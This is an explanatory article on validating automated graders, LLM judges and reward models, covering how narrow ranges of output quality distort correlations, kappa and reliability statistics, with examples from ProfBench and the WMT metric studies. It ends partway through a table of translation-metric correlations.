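# Validating Automated Graders and Reward Models on a Narrow Range of Model Outputs

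## What does it mean to validate an automated grader, and over what range of outputs?

An automated grader is a system that scores or judges an AI model's outputs in place of people. Developers need graders because language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce far more text than anyone has time to read. Before relying on a grader, developers usually validate it by collecting human judgments or verified answers for a sample of outputs and measuring how often the grader agrees with them. The result depends heavily on which outputs are in the sample.

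*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA, is a fairly typical case. Experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote tasks that call for a report of several pages, and for each task they listed the criteria a good report should meet. They then marked whether each report met each criterion. All the reports they marked came from three models, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528, which the team believed to be the best available for such work in July 2025. The team used these marks to compare dozens of candidate judges and pick one. That judge then scored reports from a much wider group of models, from the small and cheap GPT-4.1-nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku up to GPT-5.

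Now suppose a developer adopts the judge and uses it to score reports from a small model meant for phones, an early checkpoint (a copy of a model saved partway through training), and, a year later, the developer's next big model. No expert has marked any reports from these models. How well does the judge's performance on three strong models from 2025 predict its performance on these?

### The terms

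Automated graders come in several forms. A language-model judge is a language model prompted to assess an answer. A verifier decides whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing it with a known solution. A learned metric, common in machine translation, is a model trained on past human ratings to predict new ones. Some graders score one output at a time, and others pick the better of two. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, warns that these two modes can disagree. A judge might score one answer 5 and another 4, yet prefer the second when comparing them side by side.

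A reward model also scores responses, but developers use the scores to train another model or to choose among its responses. A mistake in a reward model therefore affects the behaviour of the model being trained, as well as the reported results.

The generator is the model whose outputs the grader grades. A gold label is the human or verified judgment that researchers check the grader against. Gold labels can be wrong, since experts make mistakes too.

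The validation range is the spread of quality and the set of generators in the outputs researchers used to check the grader. The target range is the spread of quality and the set of generators in the outputs it will be used to grade. In ProfBench, the validation range covers three generators and the target range covers dozens. A reward model's target range changes during training because training changes the generator. On-policy outputs, which are sampled from the model developers are currently training or selecting from, may look quite different at the end of a run than at the start.

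Both ranges have two parts, the quality of the outputs and the models that generated them, and one part can be wide while the other is narrow. Three strong models will give almost nothing but good answers to easy questions but plenty of bad answers to very hard ones, and the ProfBench experts aimed for tasks that the best models of the day would find difficult. So a set can have a decent spread of quality and still contain only the kinds of mistake that strong models make.

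### The measures

A validity coefficient measures how well a grader's scores track the gold labels. Different coefficients can give quite different impressions of the same grader on the same outputs.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. If experts give four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the grader gives them 5, 6, 7 and 8, the Pearson correlation is 1, even though the grader scored the worst answer three points too high.

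A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. A grader that gave those same four answers 1, 2, 3 and 90 would have a perfect rank correlation but a Pearson correlation of about 0.79. Spearman's correlation uses the differences between each answer's two ranks, and Kendall's uses the number of pairs of answers that the two rankings put in the same order.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the grader orders as the gold labels do. Three answers make three pairs, so a grader that gets two of the pairs right scores 67%. Guessing would get about 50%, which is worth remembering when a figure of 60% sounds respectable. (Ties need a rule of their own, and different studies choose different ones.)

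Labels are often just pass or fail, and the obvious measure is then the share of outputs on which the grader and the experts agree. This measure makes the grader look better than it is when nearly everything passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by discounting the agreement expected by chance, given how often the grader and the experts assign each label. If experts pass 90 of 100 answers and the grader passes all 100, they agree on 90% of the answers, but kappa is zero.

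The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. If a grader accepts 81 of the 90 correct answers in the same set of 100 and rejects 5 of the 10 incorrect ones, its TPR is 90% and its TNR is 50%. The TNR is based on only ten answers, which is a common problem with strong generators because they produce few incorrect outputs.

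Because each measure misses something, some studies use more than one. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests judges first with Pearson correlation and then with Cohen's kappa. A judge like the overly lenient one above could pass the first test and fail the second. The paper also sorts correlations into named bands and calls those of 0.80 or higher "very strong". Such bands are convenient, but they give 0.80 the same label on every set of outputs, even though its meaning depends on the set.

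### Reliability, validity and the two levels

A grader is reliable if its verdicts are consistent, either across repeated runs or with those of other graders, and valid if its verdicts are right. A judge that gives every essay a 7 is perfectly consistent but useless for telling good essays from bad ones.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, kept the two apart by design. They had three language-model judges and three senior law students rate the same kind of material, a model's analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and they looked at agreement among the judges separately from agreement between judges and students. Their phrase for a judge that does well on the first and badly on the second is "reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation". (All the analyses came from one model, GPT-5.4, under three different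 prompts. As validation ranges go, a single generator is about as narrow as it gets.)

Human judgments also need to be reliable, because no grader can agree with two experts who often disagree with each other. For most of the 2025 language pairs in WMT, a yearly machine translation competition, the organisers collected two human judgments of each translation. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that this makes it possible to treat one annotator as a metric and see how well a person would have done.

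Validity also depends on what is being compared. At the item level, a valid grader can tell a better output from a worse one. At the system level, it can tell a better model from a worse one by their average scores. A grader can be good at one and poor at the other. Random errors on single outputs largely cancel in an average, so a rather noisy grader may still rank models well, but errors that lean towards one model don't cancel. A judge that adds half a point to everything one model writes may look fine item by item and still rank that model above a slightly better rival. Wang and colleagues looked for this sort of favouritism, though only among the three generators they had labels for. With three generators, a system-level comparison has only three data points, even if there are thousands of individual marks.

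"Item level" has two meanings in practice. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) computes a correlation across different models' outputs for each input, then averages over inputs. Other studies pool all outputs and compute a single correlation, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does with 300 samples of model behaviour. Pooling lets differences between models affect the item-level correlation. If the pool mixes outputs from a very good model and a very bad one, a grader that can only recognise which model wrote a text will appear able to judge individual texts.

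### Why validation sets are narrow

The most obvious reason to validate a grader on only a few top models is that labels are expensive. Each ProfBench task took an annotator 10 to 20 hours, and Wang and colleagues note that physicists with doctorates and industry experience are hard to recruit. A fourth generator would have required another round of marking on every task. If a team can afford labels for only three models, it will tend to pick the three best, because its readers care about those most.

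Current models are also the most convenient source of outputs for validation, because querying them takes only a few lines of code. Older models may have been retired, companies often don't release early checkpoints, and next year's models don't exist yet.

Filtering can also narrow the range of outputs used for validation. Teams have good reason to remove the worst outputs, such as blank or unfinished answers, before they pay experts to label the rest. Sometimes they exclude whole systems. In 2025 the WMT translation task received submissions from 36 teams, and the organisers could not afford human evaluation of them all. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) describes how the organisers chose which systems to evaluate. They scored every system with automatic metrics, took the eight highest-scoring systems among those that were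 small, open and built from public data, and then added the highest-scoring remaining systems until they had 18, or somewhat more for some languages. The weaker systems left out of this group got their official final ranks from the automatic metrics alone, and no annotator has checked the metrics on those systems' translations.

The metrics also helped determine which translations researchers would later use to test metrics. If all the metrics badly underrate an unusual but good system, its translations may never reach an annotator, and the mistake would then go unnoticed.

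WMT is more careful than most. Its places for small open systems bring in some weaker output, and the organisers sent annotators the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed most. Lavie and colleagues also describe a wide range of translation quality as one of their aims. A team that labels output from three frontier models has taken none of these steps.

Even a team with a generous budget has to guess the target range. *Beyond Correlation* (2024), on models that rate the quality of media such as audio and video, points out that each dataset has its own range of quality and that nobody can be certain beforehand whether it fits the application. Text graders have the same problem, because the people who validate them often don't know who will use them or on what.

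### A changed sample or a changed grader

Suppose the borrowed judge from the opening correlates less well with experts on a new set of outputs than it did in validation. There are two very different explanations for this, and people often confuse them.

One possibility is that only the sample has changed. A judge whose score is always one point above or below the expert's, at random, will get the order mostly right on answers that run from 1 to 10, since a one-point error rarely matters when answers lie several points apart. On answers that experts all rate between 8 and 9, the errors are larger than the differences between answers, so the order comes out close to random. The correlation falls sharply even though the judge's errors are the same size as before. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities, have known about this effect for more than a century and have a formula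 for its size.

The other explanation is that the grader's errors have changed because it is grading a different kind of output, even though its software is identical. For example, the judge may treat fluent prose as a sign of correctness. This works well enough on a weak model, whose wrong answers tend to be muddled, but much less well on a strong model that writes wrong derivations as smoothly as right ones. The judge then really does pass more wrong answers, and no statistical analysis of the old sample would have revealed this. Errors can also shift the other way. A judge that grades polished reports well may misread the broken formatting of an early checkpoint and fail correct answers.

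A correlation alone can't distinguish these cases, and often both are present. Comparing the judge's errors on outputs that experts consider equally good can separate them. If the judge's scores are off by the same amount whichever model wrote the answer, the cause is the sample. If the judge scores one model's mediocre answers accurately but another's far too high, the grader's errors have changed. TPR and TNR help somewhat because they stay the same when only the proportion of correct answers changes, but they still shift if the wrong answers become harder to spot.

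*Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter on correcting correlations, uses the term "range restriction" when a sample varies less than the population of interest and "range enhancement" when it varies more. Its example of restriction is an elite college that admits only students above a certain score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Among those students, SAT scores correlate less strongly with scores on a rival test than they do among test-takers in general.

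For graders, restriction occurs when a team validates a judge only on strong outputs and then uses it on everything. If the judge's errors stay the same, the coefficient will usually be too low, and the team may discard a judge that would have separated good models from bad ones well. Enhancement occurs when a team validates a judge on a wide mix of outputs and then uses it to choose between two nearly equal models. The coefficient will usually be too high for that job, and the team will trust rankings that are mostly noise.

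Range enhancement is easy to fall into because a wide mix of outputs looks like good practice. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes that most benchmarks for testing summarization metrics include summaries from systems of varying quality. But in practice, researchers usually compare systems whose automatic scores lie close together, as *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) observes. Sometimes a team widens the range on purpose. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the 300 samples came in equal parts from the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores. The paper warns that its agreement figures benefit from this "deliberately widened score range" and apply to that subset.

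Whether a set of outputs is restricted or enhanced depends on the outputs the grader will be used to judge. The three ProfBench generators are a narrow sample for ranking every model on the market, but they may be a wide one for choosing between two checkpoints of a single model saved a day apart. Next year's model may produce reports that vary as much as those from the three generators but are all better. The range would then have shifted without changing in width, and we would still need to find out whether the judge makes different mistakes on better reports.

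## How does a narrow range of quality change the measured validity of a grader?

If a judge makes errors of the same size on every output, its correlation with expert scores falls as the range of quality narrows. A judge with a correlation of 0.80 on answers that run from awful to excellent would get about 0.55 on a set with half the spread, and about 0.37 on a set with three tenths of the spread.

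### The formula

Suppose experts rate answers out of ten, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and its square is the variance.) The judge's score for each answer is the experts' rating plus a random error, which has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and doesn't depend on the answer's quality.

The judge's errors are unrelated to the experts' scores, so the variances of the two add. The judge's scores therefore have a variance of 2² + 1.5² = 6.25 and a standard deviation of 2.5. For the same reason, the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' is the experts' standard deviation divided by the judge's, 2 / 2.5 = 0.80.

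In a narrower set, the experts' ratings might have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the judge's errors are as large as before, its ratings have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.80, and their correlation with the experts' ratings is 1 / 1.80, or 0.55. If the experts' standard deviation falls to 0.6, the correlation falls to 0.37.

The general version works with shares of variance. Write r for the correlation on the wide set. Then r² is the share of the variance in the judge's scores that comes from real differences between answers, and 1 − r² is the share that comes from error. Here the shares are 0.64 and 0.36. Let u be the restricted standard deviation divided by the unrestricted one, so that u = 0.5 means half the spread. Narrowing the set multiplies the real part by u² and leaves the error part alone, so the two parts now add up to 1 − r² + u²r². The new correlation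 is the square root of the real part's share of that total:

restricted correlation = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, gives the same formula in slightly different algebra. The paper is about how well hiring tests predict job performance. Researchers in that field mostly use the formula in reverse, to estimate the wide-range correlation from a narrow-range one, which raises separate problems.

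Narrowing the range lowers a good grader's correlation less than a poor one's. At half the spread, a correlation of 0.95 falls to 0.84, while a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.28. The formula also covers a wider range, known as range enhancement. With u = 1.5, the correlation for the judge in the example rises from 0.80 to 0.89, even though its grading has not improved.

### Assumptions and score ceilings

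*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) spells out the formula's two assumptions for medical school admissions. The relation between the two sets of scores has to follow a straight line, and the errors around that line have to be equally large at every level. If both assumptions hold, the correlation doesn't depend on where on the scale the narrow set lies, so answers rated 2 to 4 should give the same correlation as equally spread answers rated 7 to 9. If a judge does worse on excellent answers than on equally spread poor ones, the narrow range can't be the whole reason.

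A score ceiling breaks both assumptions. On a ten-point scale, a judge can overrate an answer worth 9.5 by at most half a point. Near the top, the judge's average score therefore stops rising in step with quality, and its errors shrink because the scale limits overrating. The ceiling also affects expert scores. If experts give two answers full marks although one is better, no grader can earn credit for telling the two apart.

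A narrow range of quality seems to have weakened the measured correlation in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), which compared a judge's scores from 1 to 5 with the average scores of 16 human experts. The judge and the experts both gave nearly everything close to full marks for how actionable the advice was, and the correlation between their scores was not statistically significant. The paper attributes this to the restricted range. It also reports that the judge was usually within one point of the experts' average across all the qualities it measured. This is somewhat reassuring, but scoring within one point takes very little skill when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5.

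Range restriction can also be blamed for low correlations that it doesn't fully explain. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) used GPT-4o to mark models' written answers to questions from Japan's national school assessment. For the Japanese-language questions, the correlation between GPT-4o's marks and the human marks was close to zero across models. It fell to −0.60 when the open-weight models, which anyone can download, were excluded. The paper lists three likely causes: human-marked accuracy of around 25% for every model, only four questions, and cases where GPT-4o gave a model zero. A narrow range could explain some of the near-zero figure. But in the formula the restricted correlation always has the same sign as the original, so a narrower range of quality can't by itself turn a positive correlation negative. With so few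 questions, chance is an obvious possible explanation for the −0.60.

### Selecting on quality, on the grader's score or on the model

In the example, the narrow set had a narrow range of gold quality, as it would if a team kept only the answers that experts rated highly. This kind of selection doesn't change how the judge scores answers of a given quality. The line that predicts the judge's score from the experts' rating still has a slope of 1, and the errors around it stay at 1.5 points. But the line that predicts the experts' rating from the judge's score gets flatter. An extra point from the judge goes with an extra 0.64 of a point from the experts in the wide set, but only 0.31 in the narrow set, which has half the spread.

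Teams also select outputs by the grader's own score, for example by sending annotators only high-scoring outputs. This reverses the effects, so selection changes the slope that predicts the grader's score from the experts' rating but not the experts' average rating at each grader score.

The formula still works, but u now has to describe the spread of the judge's scores. If a team halves that spread, the spread of the experts' ratings falls to about 72% of its original value. Using u = 0.72 would predict a correlation of 0.69, while the correct value, u = 0.5, gives 0.55.

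Psychologists call range restriction direct when people are selected on the test itself, and indirect when they are selected on anything else. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Austrian medical schools, which choose students purely on an entrance exam. Among the admitted students, scores on that exam are directly restricted, while scores on any other test are restricted only to the extent that they correlate with exam scores.

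The difference matters when a team compares graders. Suppose two metrics each have a correlation of 0.80 with gold quality, and their errors are unrelated. A team keeps the top half of outputs by the first metric's score, which cuts the spread of that score to 60% of its original value. Among the remaining outputs, the first metric correlates with gold quality at 0.62 and the second at 0.72. The team would conclude that the second metric is better, but the gap exists only because the team filtered on the first metric's scores.

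Filtering on a combined score causes a further distortion. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants with unrelated test scores and school grades, and admitted the top 20% by their sum. Among those admitted, the test and the grade had a correlation of −0.71, because anyone with a low score on one needed a high score on the other. The test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among all applicants but 0.37 among those admitted. A team that filters outputs by the average of two metrics and then validates each metric on the remaining outputs should expect similar distortions.

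Selecting samples by the grader's score can also widen the range. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* selected 300 samples for a wide spread of judge scores. For one trait, guardedness, the judges' average scores for each model correlated with people's at 0.78 when both came from those 300 samples, and at 0.63 when the judges' averages came from all 2,500 samples. The wider range probably explains only part of that gap, because the people and the judges did not score the same set in the second comparison.

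A team that labels outputs from a few strong models is selecting on a third variable, the model that wrote the output. How much this narrows the quality of single outputs depends on how strongly quality correlates with the model. Sackett and colleagues calculated the effect for hiring tests. Keeping the top half of applicants on a test cuts the spread of that test's scores to 0.60 of its original value. Keeping the top half on another measure that correlates with the test at 0.5 or less leaves the spread at 0.90 or more. By the range-restriction formula, a correlation of 0.80 would fall to 0.62 in the first case and stay at 0.77 or more in the second. Strong and weak models both write some good and some bad answers, so validating on strong models alone may lower the correlation across single outputs less than one would fear.

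A narrow range of quality affects system-level comparisons much more than comparisons of single answers, because choosing models of similar quality can nearly eliminate the range of their averages while barely changing the range of single answers. If the judge in the example scores 100 answers from each model, its random error in each model's average is 0.15 points. Among models whose true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the judge's averages correlate with the true ones at 0.96. Among a few leading models whose true averages have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the correlation is 0.55.

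All of this assumes that the grader treats equally good answers alike, whichever model wrote them. If it doesn't, dropping a model can move the correlation in either direction. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated benchmark's scores with experts' rankings of long research reports from six AI systems. The Kendall correlation was 0.40 across all six systems and 0.70 without Elicit, a commercial research assistant. The benchmark tended to rate Elicit's reports higher than the experts did, perhaps partly because the researchers had reformatted them. Removing Elicit, the system the benchmark misjudged most, raised the correlation even though it left fewer systems to compare.

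Sometimes a third variable produces the correlation between a grader's scores and human scores. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, describes a hypothetical metric that measures only how hard a question is and ignores the answer. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so this metric would correlate with human scores. But it would give every system the same score, so it would be useless for comparing them. If a team tested it on answers to a single question, the correlation would vanish. Correcting for the narrower range would be a mistake here, because the low correlation accurately reflects the metric's inability to judge answers.

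### The gold labels get less reliable too

The example treated the experts' ratings as exact, which they never are. When outputs are close in quality, experts disagree with each other more. In Hwang and colleagues' comparisons, two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs of reports, and the benchmark agreed with the experts on 51.6%. A tie was also a possible verdict, so these rates are better than they look. When the researchers kept only three clearly different systems, one strong, one middling and one weak, both rates rose substantially.

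The reliability of a set of labels is the share of their variance that reflects real differences rather than raters' errors. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, on how consistently supervisors rate employees, uses a standard formula for the effect of range:

full-range reliability = 1 − u² × (1 − restricted reliability)

Here u is again the restricted standard deviation over the unrestricted one, this time for the ratings themselves. Take labels with a reliability of 0.90, so that raters' errors make up 10% of the variance. If the standard deviation of the ratings halves, their variance falls to a quarter. The errors haven't changed, so they now make up 40% of it, and reliability is 0.60. (If the true differences halve instead, reliability falls to 0.69, because the raters' errors keep the ratings from bunching up quite so much.)

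Unreliable labels limit how highly any grader can correlate with them. Even a grader that returned the true quality of every output would correlate with the labels only at the square root of their reliability. In this example, that limit drops from 0.95 to 0.77. A correlation of 0.70 would be fairly modest when the limit is 0.95 but close to the best possible when it is 0.77.

Averaging scores from more raters helps because their errors partly cancel. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, one expert's scores typically correlated with another's at 0.16, but the judge's scores correlated with the average of all 16 experts at about 0.7. If the study had used a single expert, the judge might have seemed to be a poor grader.

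### Pass-or-fail labels

With pass-or-fail labels, a narrow range usually means a lopsided share of correct outputs, as when a strong model does easy tasks.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a judge whose TPR is 0.9 and whose TNR is 0.7. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, this judge accepts 810 of them and 30 of the 100 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 0.88 (880 of 1,000), and its precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, is 0.96 (810 of 840). If only 300 of the 1,000 outputs are correct, it accepts 270 of them and 210 of the 700 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to 0.76 and its precision to 0.56. The table shows the same judge's results for other shares of correct outputs.

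| Share of outputs that are correct | Share the judge accepts | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 84% | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 89% | 0.90 | 0.997 | 0.10 |

Accuracy and precision rise with the share of correct outputs. Kappa is highest when that share is moderate and falls sharply when nearly all outputs are correct, because chance alone would then produce nearly as much agreement. So a team that validates this judge on a very strong model could report near-perfect precision or a very low kappa from the same labels.

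Medical researchers know well that Cohen's kappa can be low despite high agreement when most cases fall into one category, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls a paradox. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners each give 60 eyes a yes or a no and agree on 53 of them. Kappa is 0.18 if 52 of those agreements are on yes and one is on no, but 0.77 if 27 are on yes and 26 are on no.

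The judge's acceptance rate is also misleading. Lee and colleagues show that for this judge it is higher than the true share of correct outputs when that share is below 75%, and lower when it is above 75%. But differences between models shrink by a constant factor, which *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows is TPR + TNR − 1, or 0.6 here. If 30% of one model's outputs and 90% of another's are correct, the judge accepts 48% and 84%, so a 60-point difference becomes 36 points.

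For this reason Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR. It would be 0.80 in every row of the table. Plain accuracy can mislead, as in one of their own cases, where two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 outputs, 8.3% of which were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless outputs. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B had the higher plain accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but only because violations were rare. If more than about 27% of the outputs had been violations, Judge A's would have been higher. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy whatever the share of violations, but balanced accuracy gives both error rates equal weight, which won't suit every use.

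As with the continuous scores, which statistics stay the same depends on how the team picked the outputs. TPR and TNR stay the same when the team selects on the gold label. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by varying the share of passing outputs in a labelled set from 30% to 70% and using that set to estimate the pass rate of a second set, which stayed at about 51%. Estimates that used the judge's error rates stayed almost exactly right. Estimates that used the average gold label at each judge score were 0.14 too low at one extreme and 0.14 too high at the other.

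Selecting outputs by the judge's verdict has the opposite effect. Suppose a team uses the judge on the set with 90% correct outputs, then has experts label 100 outputs that it accepted and 100 that it rejected, in order to find more failures. Precision is still 0.96, but the measured TPR is 0.63 instead of the true 0.9, and the measured TNR is 0.92 instead of 0.7, so the team would mistake a lenient judge for a harsh one.

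Even selection on the gold label can change the error rates if it changes what the wrong outputs are like. Pfaffel and colleagues distinguish natural pass-or-fail outcomes, such as whether a student graduated, from artificial ones that cut a continuous scale in two. Many pass marks for model outputs are artificial in this sense. If the pass mark is 5 out of 10, the judge from the first example, with its random error of 1.5 points, rejects 98% of a weak model's failed answers when they are worth about 2 points each. A strong model's failures are more likely to be near misses. If they are worth 4.5 points each, the judge rejects only 63% of them. The TNR falls by about a third, although the judge's random error is still 1.5 points.

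Selecting outputs on a third variable can also change a grader's measured validity. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) warns that if the riskiest and most widely seen posts are also the hardest to judge, error rates from a convenient validation set will be wrong for the content that matters most. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that a team can reuse a judge's error rates on another model's outputs only if it assumes that the rates are the same for both models.

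### Reliability without gold labels

Teams without gold labels sometimes use reliability statistics that need only the judge's verdicts. These statistics are even easier to misread, because the range of the outputs affects them just as strongly and there is nothing to compare them with.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures internal consistency. For a checklist, this means how far answers that meet one item also tend to meet the others. KR-20 is high when some answers meet most of the items and others meet few, but it is close to zero when all the answers are about equally good, even when every verdict is correct.

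Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that an answer might contain. Zhu chose which claims went into each answer, and so knew the correct verdicts in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then judged whether each claim was present. It returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong, nearly always because it accepted a claim that wasn't there.

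Zhu computed a KR-20 of 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have got essentially the same score, so the 0.52 mainly reflects how Zhu built the answers and is not evidence that the judge was unreliable.

The two values matched partly by luck. If the judge had made the same number of errors at random, KR-20 would have averaged about 0.47. Instead, its errors clustered, with several in one answer and none in the next, which made the answers look more different and pushed KR-20 back up. The sample is also small, so the true difference between the two values could be as much as 0.07 in either direction.

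In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in the share of claims they contained. When every answer had the same chance of containing each claim, KR-20 averaged 0.01. As that chance varied more widely from answer to answer, KR-20 rose to 0.10, 0.32, 0.52 and finally 0.68. By comparison, raising the judge's error rate from zero to 5% on the most varied answers lowered KR-20 by only 0.04. A much worse judge can even have a slightly higher KR-20 if its answers vary more. KR-20 was 0.457 for a judge that was wrong 20% of the time on the most varied answers, and 0.451 for one that was wrong 10% of the time on a somewhat narrower set.

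The experiment used one judge and artificial answers, and its 4.72% error rate is probably lower than the rate on a realistic task. Counting the judge's unusable verdicts as errors would raise the measured rate to 18.3%. These limitations don't make KR-20 a good measure of the judge, because the problem is in how the coefficient works.

The mistake already appears in published work on judges. Zhu points to a 2026 paper by Choi and colleagues, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, which uses a different reliability statistic and treats a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. That statistic also falls when the outputs are similar in quality, so a competent judge could score below 0.7 only because the outputs it was given were about equally good.

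## Do graders fail on the best systems, or on any systems of similar quality?

Graders rank systems less accurately when the systems are similar in quality, and this seems to be as true of bad systems as of good ones. It is still unsettled whether graders are even less accurate on the best systems. Researchers in machine translation and summarization have argued about this since 2019, when metrics appeared to stop working just as the systems were getting good.

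If a metric can't rank the four best systems only because they are similar in quality, it may still distinguish a leading system from a mediocre one. If metrics score good output inaccurately even when systems differ in quality, that comparison is unreliable too.

### The 2019 finding

The argument started with WMT's 2019 competition for translation metrics. *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) compared metrics with human ratings for 233 translation systems in 18 language pairs (English–German, for example, means translation from English into German). Annotators rated individual translations on a 100-point scale. The organisers standardised each annotator's ratings, averaged them into one score per system, and calculated the Pearson correlation between these scores and each metric's scores.

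BLEU, the best-known metric, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human translation of the same text, called a reference. Across the 22 English–German systems, a standard version of BLEU had a correlation of 0.969 with the human scores. Ma and colleagues then dropped the systems that people had rated worst, a few at a time. The correlation was below 0.5 with ten systems left and negative with six or four left.

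In seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlation with human ratings also fell towards zero or below for BLEU and the other simple metrics, and it fell for most of the newer metrics too. Ma and colleagues concluded that, if the human ratings were sound, BLEU was no longer a reliable way to judge the best systems.

Ma and colleagues' own results already complicated this reading. On English–Chinese, correlations rose as the weaker systems dropped out, and several other pairs, such as English–Czech and English–Russian, showed no strong decline. On German–English, correlations rose for a few metrics that work without a reference and fell for the others. Ma and colleagues also pointed out that people struggle to rank close systems too, and that correlations get noisier as the number of systems falls. In their plot of the English–German scores, one very bad system was far from all the others,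 and it accounted for much of the 0.969 correlation.

Dropping the worst systems leaves a set that is better on average, closer together in quality, and smaller. Any of these three changes could lower a correlation.

### Windows of a fixed size

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the same data with the number of systems held constant. They sorted the systems by human score and calculated the correlation for the worst four, then moved up one system at a time to the best four. They did the same with windows of eight. If metrics fail on good systems, the correlation should decline as the window moves up.

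They found no consistent trend. The results for windows of four systems mostly showed how unstable correlations are in such small samples. On German–English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 with human judgments for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 for those ranked first to fourth, even though the two windows share three systems.

Chance would produce swings like this. If scores follow a normal distribution, a metric unrelated to quality is equally likely to show any correlation between −1 and 1 on a sample of four systems. Even a metric with a true correlation of 0.5 will show a negative one about one time in five. A negative correlation among the top four systems is therefore weak evidence that a metric fails on the best systems.

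Mathur and colleagues also checked the four language pairs in which the best systems came close to human translators. If high quality were the problem, correlations should have fallen for all four as weaker systems were removed. They fell for German–English and English–German, stayed level for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. They also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far worse than human translators.

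None of this proves that metrics work equally well at every level of quality. Most language pairs had only 10 to 15 systems, which Mathur and colleagues thought too few to settle the question. Their windows also held a fixed number of systems rather than a fixed range of quality, so four bad systems could differ much more in quality than four good ones. For single sentences, they cite a 2019 study by Fomicheva and Specia which found that, contrary to what people feared, metrics were better at telling good translations apart than bad ones.

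### What one bad system does to a correlation

The Pearson correlation gives a lot of weight to systems far from the average. Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 22 English–German systems at random. Whenever the draw included the worst system, every metric they plotted had a correlation above 0.97. Without that system, the correlations depended much more on which systems they drew.

To find outliers, they took each system's distance from the median human score and divided it by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They removed any system for which the result was more than 2.5. They used medians instead of the mean and standard deviation because outliers distort those. They looked only at human scores, because a system that a metric scores very inaccurately is evidence about the metric and should stay in.

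On English–German, this rule removed two systems. The table shows the effect on six metrics. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, and chrF compares sequences of characters. ESIM and YiSi-1 use a language model to compare meanings. YiSi-2 also compares meanings, but uses the source sentence instead of a reference.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers | Expected from the narrower range alone |
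|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.65 |

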